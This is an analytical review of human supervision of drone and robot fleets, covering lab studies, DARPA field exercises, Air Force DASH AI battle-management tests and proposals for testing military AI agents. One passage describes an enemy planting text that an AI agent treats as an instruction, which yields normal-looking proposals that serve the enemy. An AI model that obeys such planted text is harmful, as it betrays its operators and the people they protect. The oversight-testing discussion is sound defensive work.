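Porat and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise up to 15 aircraft efficiently, but the last row shows that the task behind this figure was narrow. Once the graphs made it practical to look for the cause of a fault, operators spent time doing so and could manage fewer aircraft. The same five people took part in every round, at least a month apart, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

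Controlling the aircraft was much harder. Ten operators first followed a moving vehicle through a city, once with a single drone and once with a coupled pair in which the second drone positioned itself relative to the first. They kept the target locked 42% of the time with the pair and 31% with the single drone. But when they then had to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline with three drones, seven of the ten gave up.

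In a later study, operators had tools that automatically moved a camera along a chosen path or through a list of points. With these tools, one person could watch a building with three drones and miss only about 3% of the vehicles entering or leaving. With four drones, operators felt lost, and some ignored one of the video feeds. The limit of three therefore applies to expert operators with software support and a fairly simple task.

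### Why the numbers differ

In other experiments that Porat and colleagues review, one person could control four or five vehicles in consent mode and eight to twelve in veto mode. Fan-out explains the direction of this difference, because a unit that needs no permission has a longer neglect time. But part of the higher number may come from people checking less, since participants in the four-drone experiment by Rebensky and colleagues left the most wrong labels uncorrected in veto mode.

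The kind of work can matter more than the number of machines. Porat and colleagues also tested ground robots that patrolled a fence, and found that switching between driving and watching cameras was harder than watching more cameras. Three participants missed 6% of obstacles when each drove one robot and watched its cameras. They missed 4% when they watched the cameras of five robots and drove none.

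Researchers also use different tests of what a person can "handle". Porat and colleagues relied partly on operators' reports that they were losing control. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation*, looked for the team size with the best score. Sixteen people guided two, four, six or eight simulated robots through an unknown building to collect objects. They had eight minutes and lost a point for each robot still inside at the end. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a named city on a map, a task that stood in for examining camera images.

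The average score was highest with four to six robots. Operators collected the most objects with about six, but they lost more robots with every increase in team size. Operators with eight robots could have left two outside and scored about as well as with six, but only three people did this. Most sent too many in and spent the last minute trying to get them out. Organisations can't rely on supervisors to leave spare units unused.

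### When the number changes during a mission

Units break down, run out of power or join late, so a supervisor's load can change suddenly. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared during each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

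People tended to rate their workload higher when the number had fallen by two since the previous clip than when it had stayed the same. When it had risen by two or four, they tended to rate their workload the same or lower. Hunt and colleagues interpret the first pattern as effort carried over from the larger swarm. People may instead have based each rating on their previous one, which would produce both patterns even if no effort carried over. The differences were modest, and the paper reports no significance tests for them.

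When the number of drones changed by eight, these patterns in workload disappeared, but accuracy was lower after an increase and higher after a decrease. The lower accuracy after an increase is some reason to add units a few at a time. Hunt and colleagues also suggest using larger changes to "shock" a supervisor out of leftover workload, but their accuracy results support this only for large reductions.

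### Software that suggests where to look

A supervisor with several requests waiting also has to choose which to answer first. Crandall and colleagues built a model to make that choice. It represents how a robot's state changes with and without the operator's attention, how long the operator takes to choose the next robot, and which one they choose. A computer uses the model to simulate missions with different orders of priority for each minute and searches for the order with the highest score.

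The method assumes that a new order leaves everything else unchanged, but an operator might need longer to understand a robot that the computer has chosen. Small changes in the situation can also make the model's predictions wrong. After a second experiment, Crandall and colleagues concluded that software should guide operators' attention without dictating it, so that operators can still use their own judgement.

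Barr and colleagues tested an advising agent in drone searches of a simulated town. The agent lists possible actions, predicts the state each would lead to, and estimates the long-term benefit with a model trained on human operators' missions and about 1,000 artificial variations of them. The operator sees the three best actions and may ignore them. The agent ranks drone malfunctions first. When actions are otherwise equal, it ranks alerts about possible finds higher, starting with those for which the drone's confidence is highest.

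Participants supervised six simulated drones in 20-minute missions, with and without the agent. With it, they found 20% more targets and the drones searched 26% more of the area. Workload was nearly the same (57.5 out of 100 with the agent and 58.9 without). The evidence is stronger for the larger search area than for the extra targets. The *p*-value for targets was 0.04 in a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

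The agent may have helped more by advising operators on the drones' search settings than by ranking alerts. Operators changed these settings 6.75 times per mission with the agent and 2.25 times without it, and 4.25 of the 6.75 changes came directly from its advice. They still handled many alerts that weren't on the agent's list, partly because the list took a few seconds to update.

Some of these settings control how many requests the drones send. In simulations based on eight operators' missions, Barr and colleagues raised or lowered the confidence threshold a drone had to reach before it sent an alert. Raising the threshold led to the most finds for five operators, and leaving it unchanged was best for the other three. With a higher threshold, some missing people never trigger an alert, but a busy supervisor may still find more people overall. In the queue example, cutting the requests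 from eight units by a quarter would reduce the average wait from 125 seconds to 42.

Participants thought they could manage 7.5 drones with the agent and 6.8 without it, but no one tested whether they could. They expected to gain less than one drone, so such advice seems more likely to improve supervision of a fleet than to allow a much larger one.

### One commander and 100 robots

The US agency DARPA tested a much higher ratio of robots to supervisors in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme, OFFSET. At an army training site built like a town, one "swarm commander" in a virtual-reality headset directed small drones and ground vehicles that searched for hidden markers representing people, explosives and other objects of interest. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. Julie Adams also co-wrote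 the human-collective studies.

During the last exercise, in November 2021, the researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. On a scale of about 0 to 100, they counted 60 or more as overload and 25 or less as underload. Of 12,181 usable estimates over twelve sessions, 377 were in the overload range and none in the underload range. That is 3.1%. (The paper gives 3.2%, apparently because it divides by the number of normal estimates.)

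The share of overload did not simply rise with the size of the swarm. The table lists five of the sessions and the number of real and virtual vehicles available in each.

| Session | Commander measured | Vehicles | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00, indoors | First | 26, all virtual | 9.5% |
| 13 November | First | 94 | 2.2% |
| 16 November, with official visitors | Second | 91, later 121 | 7.7% |
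| 17 November, midday, with network failures | Second | Up to 125 | 6.1% |
| 18 November, afternoon, two commanders | First | 190 | 0% |

On the visitors' day, overload reached 16% while the guests were watching and the commander was trying to keep as many vehicles as possible moving. The longest continuous overload in any session, just over four minutes, came the next day, while the commander struggled to issue orders to 30 virtual vehicles through a failing system. Equipment trouble and outside pressure could therefore be more demanding than the number of robots.

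The estimates are weak evidence that the work was manageable. A commander who follows many vehicles relies heavily on sight, but the headset left no room for an eye tracker. The researchers instead used an average visual workload from a model of a person supervising one aircraft, so the visual estimate could not rise as the swarm grew. The noise meter also failed often. Stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical workload, which would raise the total.

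The estimates also did not match what the commanders reported. The second commander had 263 of the 377 overload readings but did not recall being too overloaded to perform well. The first had fewer but described feeling "red lined" at times. Both had helped develop the system and used it for hours every week, so an ordinary soldier or rescuer might find the work harder.

### What made the ratio possible

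The commander rarely dealt with robots one at a time. Before a mission, the team wrote a plan that divided the work into stages, and the commander started each stage with a signal. On the visitors' day, the opening plan contained eight tasks, each for several vehicles. For new tasks, the commander could choose a "tactic", such as surveying a building, and let software pick suitable vehicles nearby. Oregon State University quotes Adams comparing this to a quarterback selecting a play and making small adjustments.

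The vehicles planned their own routes, and the drones returned by themselves when they finished a task or their batteries ran low. The vehicles also needed little help with identification, because the markers were printed codes that a simple camera program could read. Adams and colleagues expect that a less reliable recognition system could increase the workload. If a swarm sent a request for every rock that looked like a survivor, the queue described above would fill quickly.

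The benefit disappeared when the commander had to choose vehicles individually. In one session that mixed real and virtual drones, launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew, so the commander had to pick out the virtual drones by hand rather than leave the choice to the software. One commander said in such situations they were "stuck in the mud" and had no attention left for larger decisions.

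The figure of 100 is also a total for the whole session, and the vehicles were not all active at the same time. On the visitors' day, the commander used 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and the total reached 103 only after the team had added virtual ones. For the fan-out formula to give 100, each robot would have to need the commander's attention only about 1% of the time. The commander handled this many vehicles by supervising groups, and the number of groups was much closer to the limits in other experiments.

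### Sharing the work among people

The commander also had help from people who watched for safety hazards, changed batteries and ran the software that passed orders to the vehicles, and from a team leader who told the commander which plans and tactics to use. A different OFFSET team, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), divided its staff into five roles. Its commander followed the situation without giving the swarm orders, an operator turned the plan into tactics, and a "swarm health engineer" watched the network and the state of individual robots. The other two roles covered field operations and support.

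Adding a second person at the controls also has drawbacks. In the session with two OFFSET commanders, each took half of the area. One said this lowered their workload, but the other said it raised theirs because they had to announce possible conflicts and work out whose order had caused what near the boundary.

Porat and colleagues measured this trade-off by comparing teams with one drone per person to single operators in charge of the same number of drones. The single operators in the table had the camera tools, and the teams did not.

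| | Team of two, two drones | One person, two drones | Team of three, three drones | One person, three drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicles leaving | 2% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Missed vehicles entering | 3% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Same vehicle reported more than once | 15% | 5% | 25% | 8% |
| Time for the mission to stabilise | 10 min | 2 min | 13 min | 3.5 min |

With two drones, adding a second person barely improved accuracy and led to more duplicate reports. With three drones, the team missed fewer vehicles despite lacking the tools, but took much longer to get organised. Teams of four spent so much time talking and repeating reports that the researchers could not analyse the comparison properly.

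Porat and colleagues found that one person does better than a team when the drones' tasks are similar or their camera views overlap, but a team does better when the views are unrelated. For teams, they aim for two drones per person, with a third when necessary. They would let one person monitor up to six drones if the areas are related.

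## Do the laboratory findings hold in real operations?

Some laboratory findings have held up in field tests. Expert supervisors rarely took over from capable robots and helped most when the robots got stuck, much as people did in simulators. But these tests took place at training sites with no enemy and no casualties, so they are weak evidence about war or a real disaster.

Most of the experiments described so far lack some features of real operations: professional supervisors, real harm, an enemy who tries to deceive, lost communications, fatigue and a chain of command. Of these, researchers have studied professional experience the most. West Point cadets followed an algorithm's advice more selectively than the public did, but seven of ten experienced military drone operators gave up when they had to do three different tasks with three drones. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems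 In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites research on remote supervision in which the time available to intervene often mattered more than experience. Experience may therefore improve supervisors' judgement without greatly increasing how much they can handle at once.

### Sixteen search missions with real robots

In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, teams sent robots into unfamiliar tunnels, caves and urban underground sites to find hidden objects, including mannequins representing survivors. A team earned a point only if its operator reported the right kind of object within 5 m of its true position. Robinson, Williams and colleagues adapted this task in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) to measure what the operator contributes. They used the system built by CSIRO Data61, an Australian-led team that tied for the top score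 in the 2021 final and placed second on a tie-break.

The researchers first analysed four one-hour runs in natural caves in Queensland. The operators steered robots by hand for less than nine minutes in total, or 3.6% of the time. The teams found 16 of 44 objects, including two that an operator had spotted on the map. Because the operators had intervened so little, the researchers asked whether the robots needed them at all.

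The other 12 missions lasted 30 minutes each, on an outdoor course in Brisbane with tunnels, ramps, stairs and dead ends. The researchers hid 16 objects and changed the layout each day. The two operators had each done about 100 earlier runs. Every day, each operator first ran a mission with full control of three or four ground robots, then watched the robots search the same course by themselves.

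Even in the "autonomous" missions, the operator checked every find before reporting it because the robots' detectors gave many false alarms. Safety staff could also stop a robot that was about to cause damage. The comparison therefore measures only the value of having a human direct the robots' movements.

| Objects found, out of 16 | With operator control | Robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first operator | 15 | 15 |
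| Course 1, second operator | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first operator | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second operator | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first operator | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second operator | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the totals as 90 and 81, or 94% and 84% of the 96 objects. The table uses their mission logs, which contain only 79 finds for the robots alone within the time limit. The published 81 apparently includes two objects that the operator reviewed after the 30 minutes ended.

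Most of the difference comes from one pair of missions. On the second course, an added obstacle left a narrow gap, and in one autonomous mission the robots failed to explore beyond it. They found seven objects, while the operator's team found 14. Without that pair, the totals are 76 and 72 out of 80, and in three of the six pairs the scores were equal. Six pairs and two operators are too few to estimate an average benefit, but the pattern matches Cody and colleagues' simulations, in which operators helped most when the collective was likely to fail by itself.

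With an operator in control, the robots also covered about 11% more ground and detected their first object 38 seconds sooner on average. Safety staff made two emergency stops in these missions and three in the autonomous ones, a difference too small to draw any conclusion from.

### What the operators did

For 70% of the mission time, the operators used "directed autonomy". They marked priority areas or assigned a task, and the robots decided among themselves which one should go and by what route. The robots worked without direction for 12% of the time. Operators steered by hand for about two minutes per mission, mostly to save time or to get a robot through a tight space.

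Directing the robots delayed the checking of finds:

| Average delay | With operator control | Robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| From a robot's detection to the operator's review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| From the review to the report | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

In the first mission, a robot detected the survivor mannequin after 43 seconds, but the operator did not look at the image until ten minutes later. Nobody had told the operators to hurry, and the scoring rewarded the number of finds rather than their speed. The fixed order of the missions also exaggerates the difference, because operators already knew the course when they watched the robots search alone. Still, a delay of several minutes could matter more to an injured person than a slightly more complete search. The operators also rated mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort higher when they were in control.

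### What they said about the robots' choices

After watching the autonomous missions, the operators trusted the robots more and expected to intervene less. One concluded that operators should "leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene". In an earlier cave run, he had seen operators who lacked confidence in the robots take manual control, roll them over and damage them.

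This trust was probably justified on the courses where the robots did well, but on the second course it could have led to losing half the objects. One operator suggested that newcomers start by watching the robots work alone, which would be good training only if they also saw the robots fail.

The operators often could not tell from a robot's route whether it had chosen well. In one mission, an operator thought the robots' paths would leave them too little time, but the robots covered the area quickly. In another, the robots spent time on large open spaces outdoors, which their software treated as unexplored ground, and missed a section of tunnel. This resembles the simulator result that predicting a collective's behaviour is separate from achieving a good outcome.

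Interventions may also have depended on the operator's mood. One operator said that trouble with the robots had put him in a worse mood than the day before, and that he felt more need to intervene. He could not tell whether this was because of his mood or because the course was harder. A command log would not have shown the reason either.

Communication was better than it would be underground after a disaster because the researchers had placed radio relays around the course beforehand. The operators still blamed poor links for many problems in other runs. They also wanted more messages from the robots. When a motor failed, the operator found out only by noticing that the robot had not moved. A request from the robot would have been useful, although most research on requests is about operators receiving too many.

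### Firefighters and the chain of command

*Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (Li, Katsiuba and colleagues, 2024) tested two autonomous drones in two live firefighting exercises. The drones helped with scouting, evacuation and rescue, and communicated through lights, sound and a screen that showed what they had detected and decided. The researchers then interviewed firefighters and bystanders.

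The results are therefore opinions from interviews. Firefighters found the visual signals adequate but thought that spoken information could overload them, and that responding to a drone immediately would take up memory they needed for the emergency. Li and colleagues write that the drones made it possible to explore the area more efficiently than a crew could without them, but this is also based on the interviews, not on a timed comparison. The researchers still think that people need to supervise the drones' decisions.

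The complaint about sound is a reason to doubt one laboratory result. In Gundappa and colleagues' online experiment, a spoken explanation helped people understand a drone's problem, but they were watching only one drone and had no other task. At a fire, the listener would also be hearing radio traffic and shouted orders. A spoken request may therefore work for an operator in a quiet control room but not for a firefighter at the scene.

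The exercises also raised the question of who should receive the drones' information, which cannot come up in experiments with a single operator. In the brigades that Li and colleagues studied, one or two commanders oversee the situation and deploy people and equipment, and any drone team works under them. Commanders and firefighters both thought the information could go to the whole crew instead of only to the commanders. This would save time, but a firefighter might then act on a sighting before the commander had decided how to respond.

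Li and colleagues cite Karl Weick's analysis of the Mann Gulch fire, which killed 13 firefighters. Weick attributed the deaths mainly to distrust of the commander's decisions, poor communication and a late understanding of the situation. Shared information might have helped with the last two, but it would not necessarily have made the crew trust an order whose reasons they could not see.

### Harm, fatigue and deception

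There is less evidence on the other missing conditions. For fatigue, the closest result is from Anthropic's test with software, in which people who had already answered 50 or more requests were less likely to refuse a dangerous one, but this concerns repetition within a session. Robinson's missions lasted 30 minutes and Cody's trials about 20, so neither shows how supervisors respond at the end of a night shift.

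The risk of real harm could make people more careful or make them freeze. Robinson's operators could at least damage expensive robots, and their earlier accident seems to have made them less willing to take over. The crew of the USS Vincennes, by contrast, rejected a correct identification under extreme stress. We can't predict from either case how a trained supervisor would usually respond when lives are at stake.

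Deception may be the most serious omission for military use. An enemy can jam a link or plant false information. Richard and colleagues describe AI agents that choose their own sources during a task. Such an agent may read a planted text and treat part of it as an instruction. The supervisor would then receive a proposal that looked normal but served the enemy. People in Holbrook's experiments often accepted a robot's worthless claim about a photograph, so there is little reason to expect them to notice a deliberate lie that came through their own system. But those experiments involved no enemy, and a soldier who expected deception might check more.

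### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

Military staff have tested AI support in the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In these two-week events in Las Vegas, software developers build tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and other forces during combat. They do not control drones themselves, and their role is closer to that of a supervisor who must approve one of a machine's proposals.

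Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* covers the first event. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) is the official account of the second. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Air Force public affairs writer Deb Henley describes the third, which included Canadian and British operators.

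| Event | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Staff decisions in a wargame | Seven times faster with AI tools | Better, according to the Air Force |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose the best weapon system for a target | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | On par with humans |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan courses of action, including routes, fuel and supporting forces | Under a minute, against about 19 for humans | 97% of plans viable with the best tools, against 48% for humans |

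The humans kept the final decision. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant in DASH 3, was sceptical at first but came to see some of the AI's plans as "80% solutions" that gave people a starting point. Her trust grew with use, as it did among Robinson's operators.

These results come from the Air Force's own announcements, and the comparisons favour the machines. One sets the best tools' 97% against 48% for typical human performance. Henley does not explain who judged the plans or by what standard. People also simulated the weather by hand, announcing events such as a closed airfield. In DASH 1, according to ExecutiveGov, battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new tools, so practice could account for part of the gain.

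A larger problem is that the DASH 2 and DASH 3 times measure how quickly software produces options, and the supervisor still has to choose one. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes for one problem. One algorithm's recommendations were valid only 70% of the time before a proposed adjustment, and at that rate about 90 of the 300 would be unusable.

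In practice, a person would look at only a few options, probably those the software ranked highest, so the software would have made much of the decision before the human saw it. To judge what the human added, a reader would need to know how often operators rejected a bad plan or replaced a good one, but the announcements for DASH 2 and 3 give neither figure.

Accounts of the tools' reliability also differ. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the DASH 3 team, said the team had seen no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant AI output. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported such errors in the Air Force's tests.

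The Air Force continued the series in 2026, holding a larger event called MASH in May. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) quotes Ohlund describing "a significant acceleration in decision-making speed" before the data analysis was finished. In a July experiment, a member of the Space Force led a mixed crew whose tools recommended actions against targets. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) quotes the Air Force Research Laboratory's lead for the event as saying that workload data supported the idea that the Air Force and Space Force face similar decision problems. These experiments involved command staffs, so they are only indirect evidence about one person directing several drones in combat.

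### Setting limits before the mission

If supervisors cannot examine every proposal, they could decide in advance what the machine may do. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose this as an alternative to "meaningful human control", in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. They base it on mission command, in which officers tell subordinates what to achieve and why, but let them work out how. The term "meaningful human command" comes from Devitt (2023), who compared such orders to the instructions patients leave for their future medical care.

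Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional story. A soldier is badly wounded, and anti-aircraft threats rule out a helicopter. The commander orders an unmanned ground vehicle to take the soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers three routes: a fast one in the open, a partly covered one, and a well-hidden one over steep ground. The commander chooses the second and gives three further instructions:

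- Put concealment ahead of speed.
- Report at once if the risk of detection rises above normal.
- Send a recommendation if a change of route adds more than 5% to the travel time.

The vehicle raises dust and slows down, which adds 2–3%. This is within its limit, so it only informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves once the link returns.

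The best argument for the proposal is that a unit can lose contact with the person who answers its requests. A unit in consent mode then stops, and in war an enemy will try to cut the link at the worst moment. A commander who has already set the purpose and the acceptable risk can let the unit continue. Hepworth and colleagues add that human control at every step would lose the speed that makes autonomy useful. Responsibility stays within the chain of command because the commander gave the order and defined its limits.

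Some field experience suggests the approach is practical. Robinson's operators spent most of their time setting priorities for robots that chose their own paths, and the OFFSET commanders handled their largest swarms with plans written before the mission. But both were exercises in which the link mostly worked and a human could intervene.

The story of the wounded soldier is not evidence that prior intent works, because the authors chose an ending in which the detour is safe, the soldier stays stable and the commander agrees afterwards. If the vehicle had met an enemy patrol on the detour, the same orders would have looked reckless. Only an experiment could show how often a machine's interpretation of its orders leads to a good result, and whether commanders set sensible limits when they have only a minute to do so.

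The orders require the vehicle to send a recommendation when a detour exceeds 5%, but do not specify what it should do if it gets no answer. The vehicle then decides by itself, although the commander wanted to be involved at that point. Advance orders therefore need to specify what the vehicle may do when the link is lost, for example by allowing a delay of up to 10% without contact.

Hepworth and colleagues are also cautious about machines. They list two of the mission command principles they examine, risk acceptance and competence, as applicable to machines, and mutual trust as inapplicable. They answer "Yes and No" for commander's intent, orders, shared understanding and disciplined initiative, the four principles on which their proposal most depends.

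### What a credible trial would measure

In June 2026, the US Department of War launched Agent Network, a system whose AI agents scan intelligence and present commanders with options, and promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues examined 240 documented testing practices, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, to see whether such promises can be kept. They found that the usual methods rely on eight assumptions that AI agents weaken.

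One assumption is that a supervisor has the understanding, authority and time to act as a control. Richard and colleagues identify the problem but leave assessing it to future work, because that requires experiments with people. Their eight criteria for effective command could serve as the outline of a trial. The measurements in the table are suggestions for applying these criteria to supervisors.

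| Criterion | Possible measurement |
|---|---|
| Information quality | Share of units, targets and civilians that the display shows correctly |
| Situational awareness | Answers to questions about the current situation |
| Understanding | Predictions of what a unit's next action will lead to |
| Shared awareness | Agreement between the operator, the commander and the next shift |
| Decision quality | Correct decisions, with errors weighted by the harm they would cause |
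| Decision timeliness | Share of requests answered before it is too late |
| Synchronization | Number of conflicting orders and duplicated tasks |
| Calibrated trust and oversight | Share of wrong proposals rejected and of right ones accepted |

The last criterion needs the most care. Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes a habit. They recommend recording each rejection and the reason. A trial also has to include proposals that the researchers know are wrong, and natural errors may be too rare to provide enough of them. Researchers need about 100 bad proposals to estimate, within ten percentage points, the share that supervisors catch. If 3% of proposals are bad, as with the best tools in DASH 3, that requires more than 3,000 proposals in all. Researchers can plant extra errors, but supervisors who see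 many of them will become more suspicious than in normal service. Anthropic avoided this by planting one dangerous command per person, which required more than a thousand people.

The trial would also have to repeat each mission several times, because an AI agent may act differently in identical conditions and each step affects the next. Richard and colleagues cite a review in which seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had reported effects smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. An apparent benefit from a new interface could easily be variation of this kind. Agents that keep a memory also change while in use, so a good result may not stay valid.

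An experiment that covers the conditions laboratories leave out should use professional crews working full shifts under a real commander. The experimenters could cut the link at random times and have an opposing team try to deceive both the machines and their supervisors. Half the missions could require approval for each important action, and the other half could use limits set in advance. This would directly test Hepworth and colleagues' proposal, including what happens when the link fails.

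No ethical trial can include deaths, so evidence on real harm has to come from operations. Richard and colleagues expect testing to continue after a system enters service, and earlier results to have an expiry date. The most useful records on supervisors would cover the proposals they rejected, the bad proposals they approved and the requests they did not answer in time.
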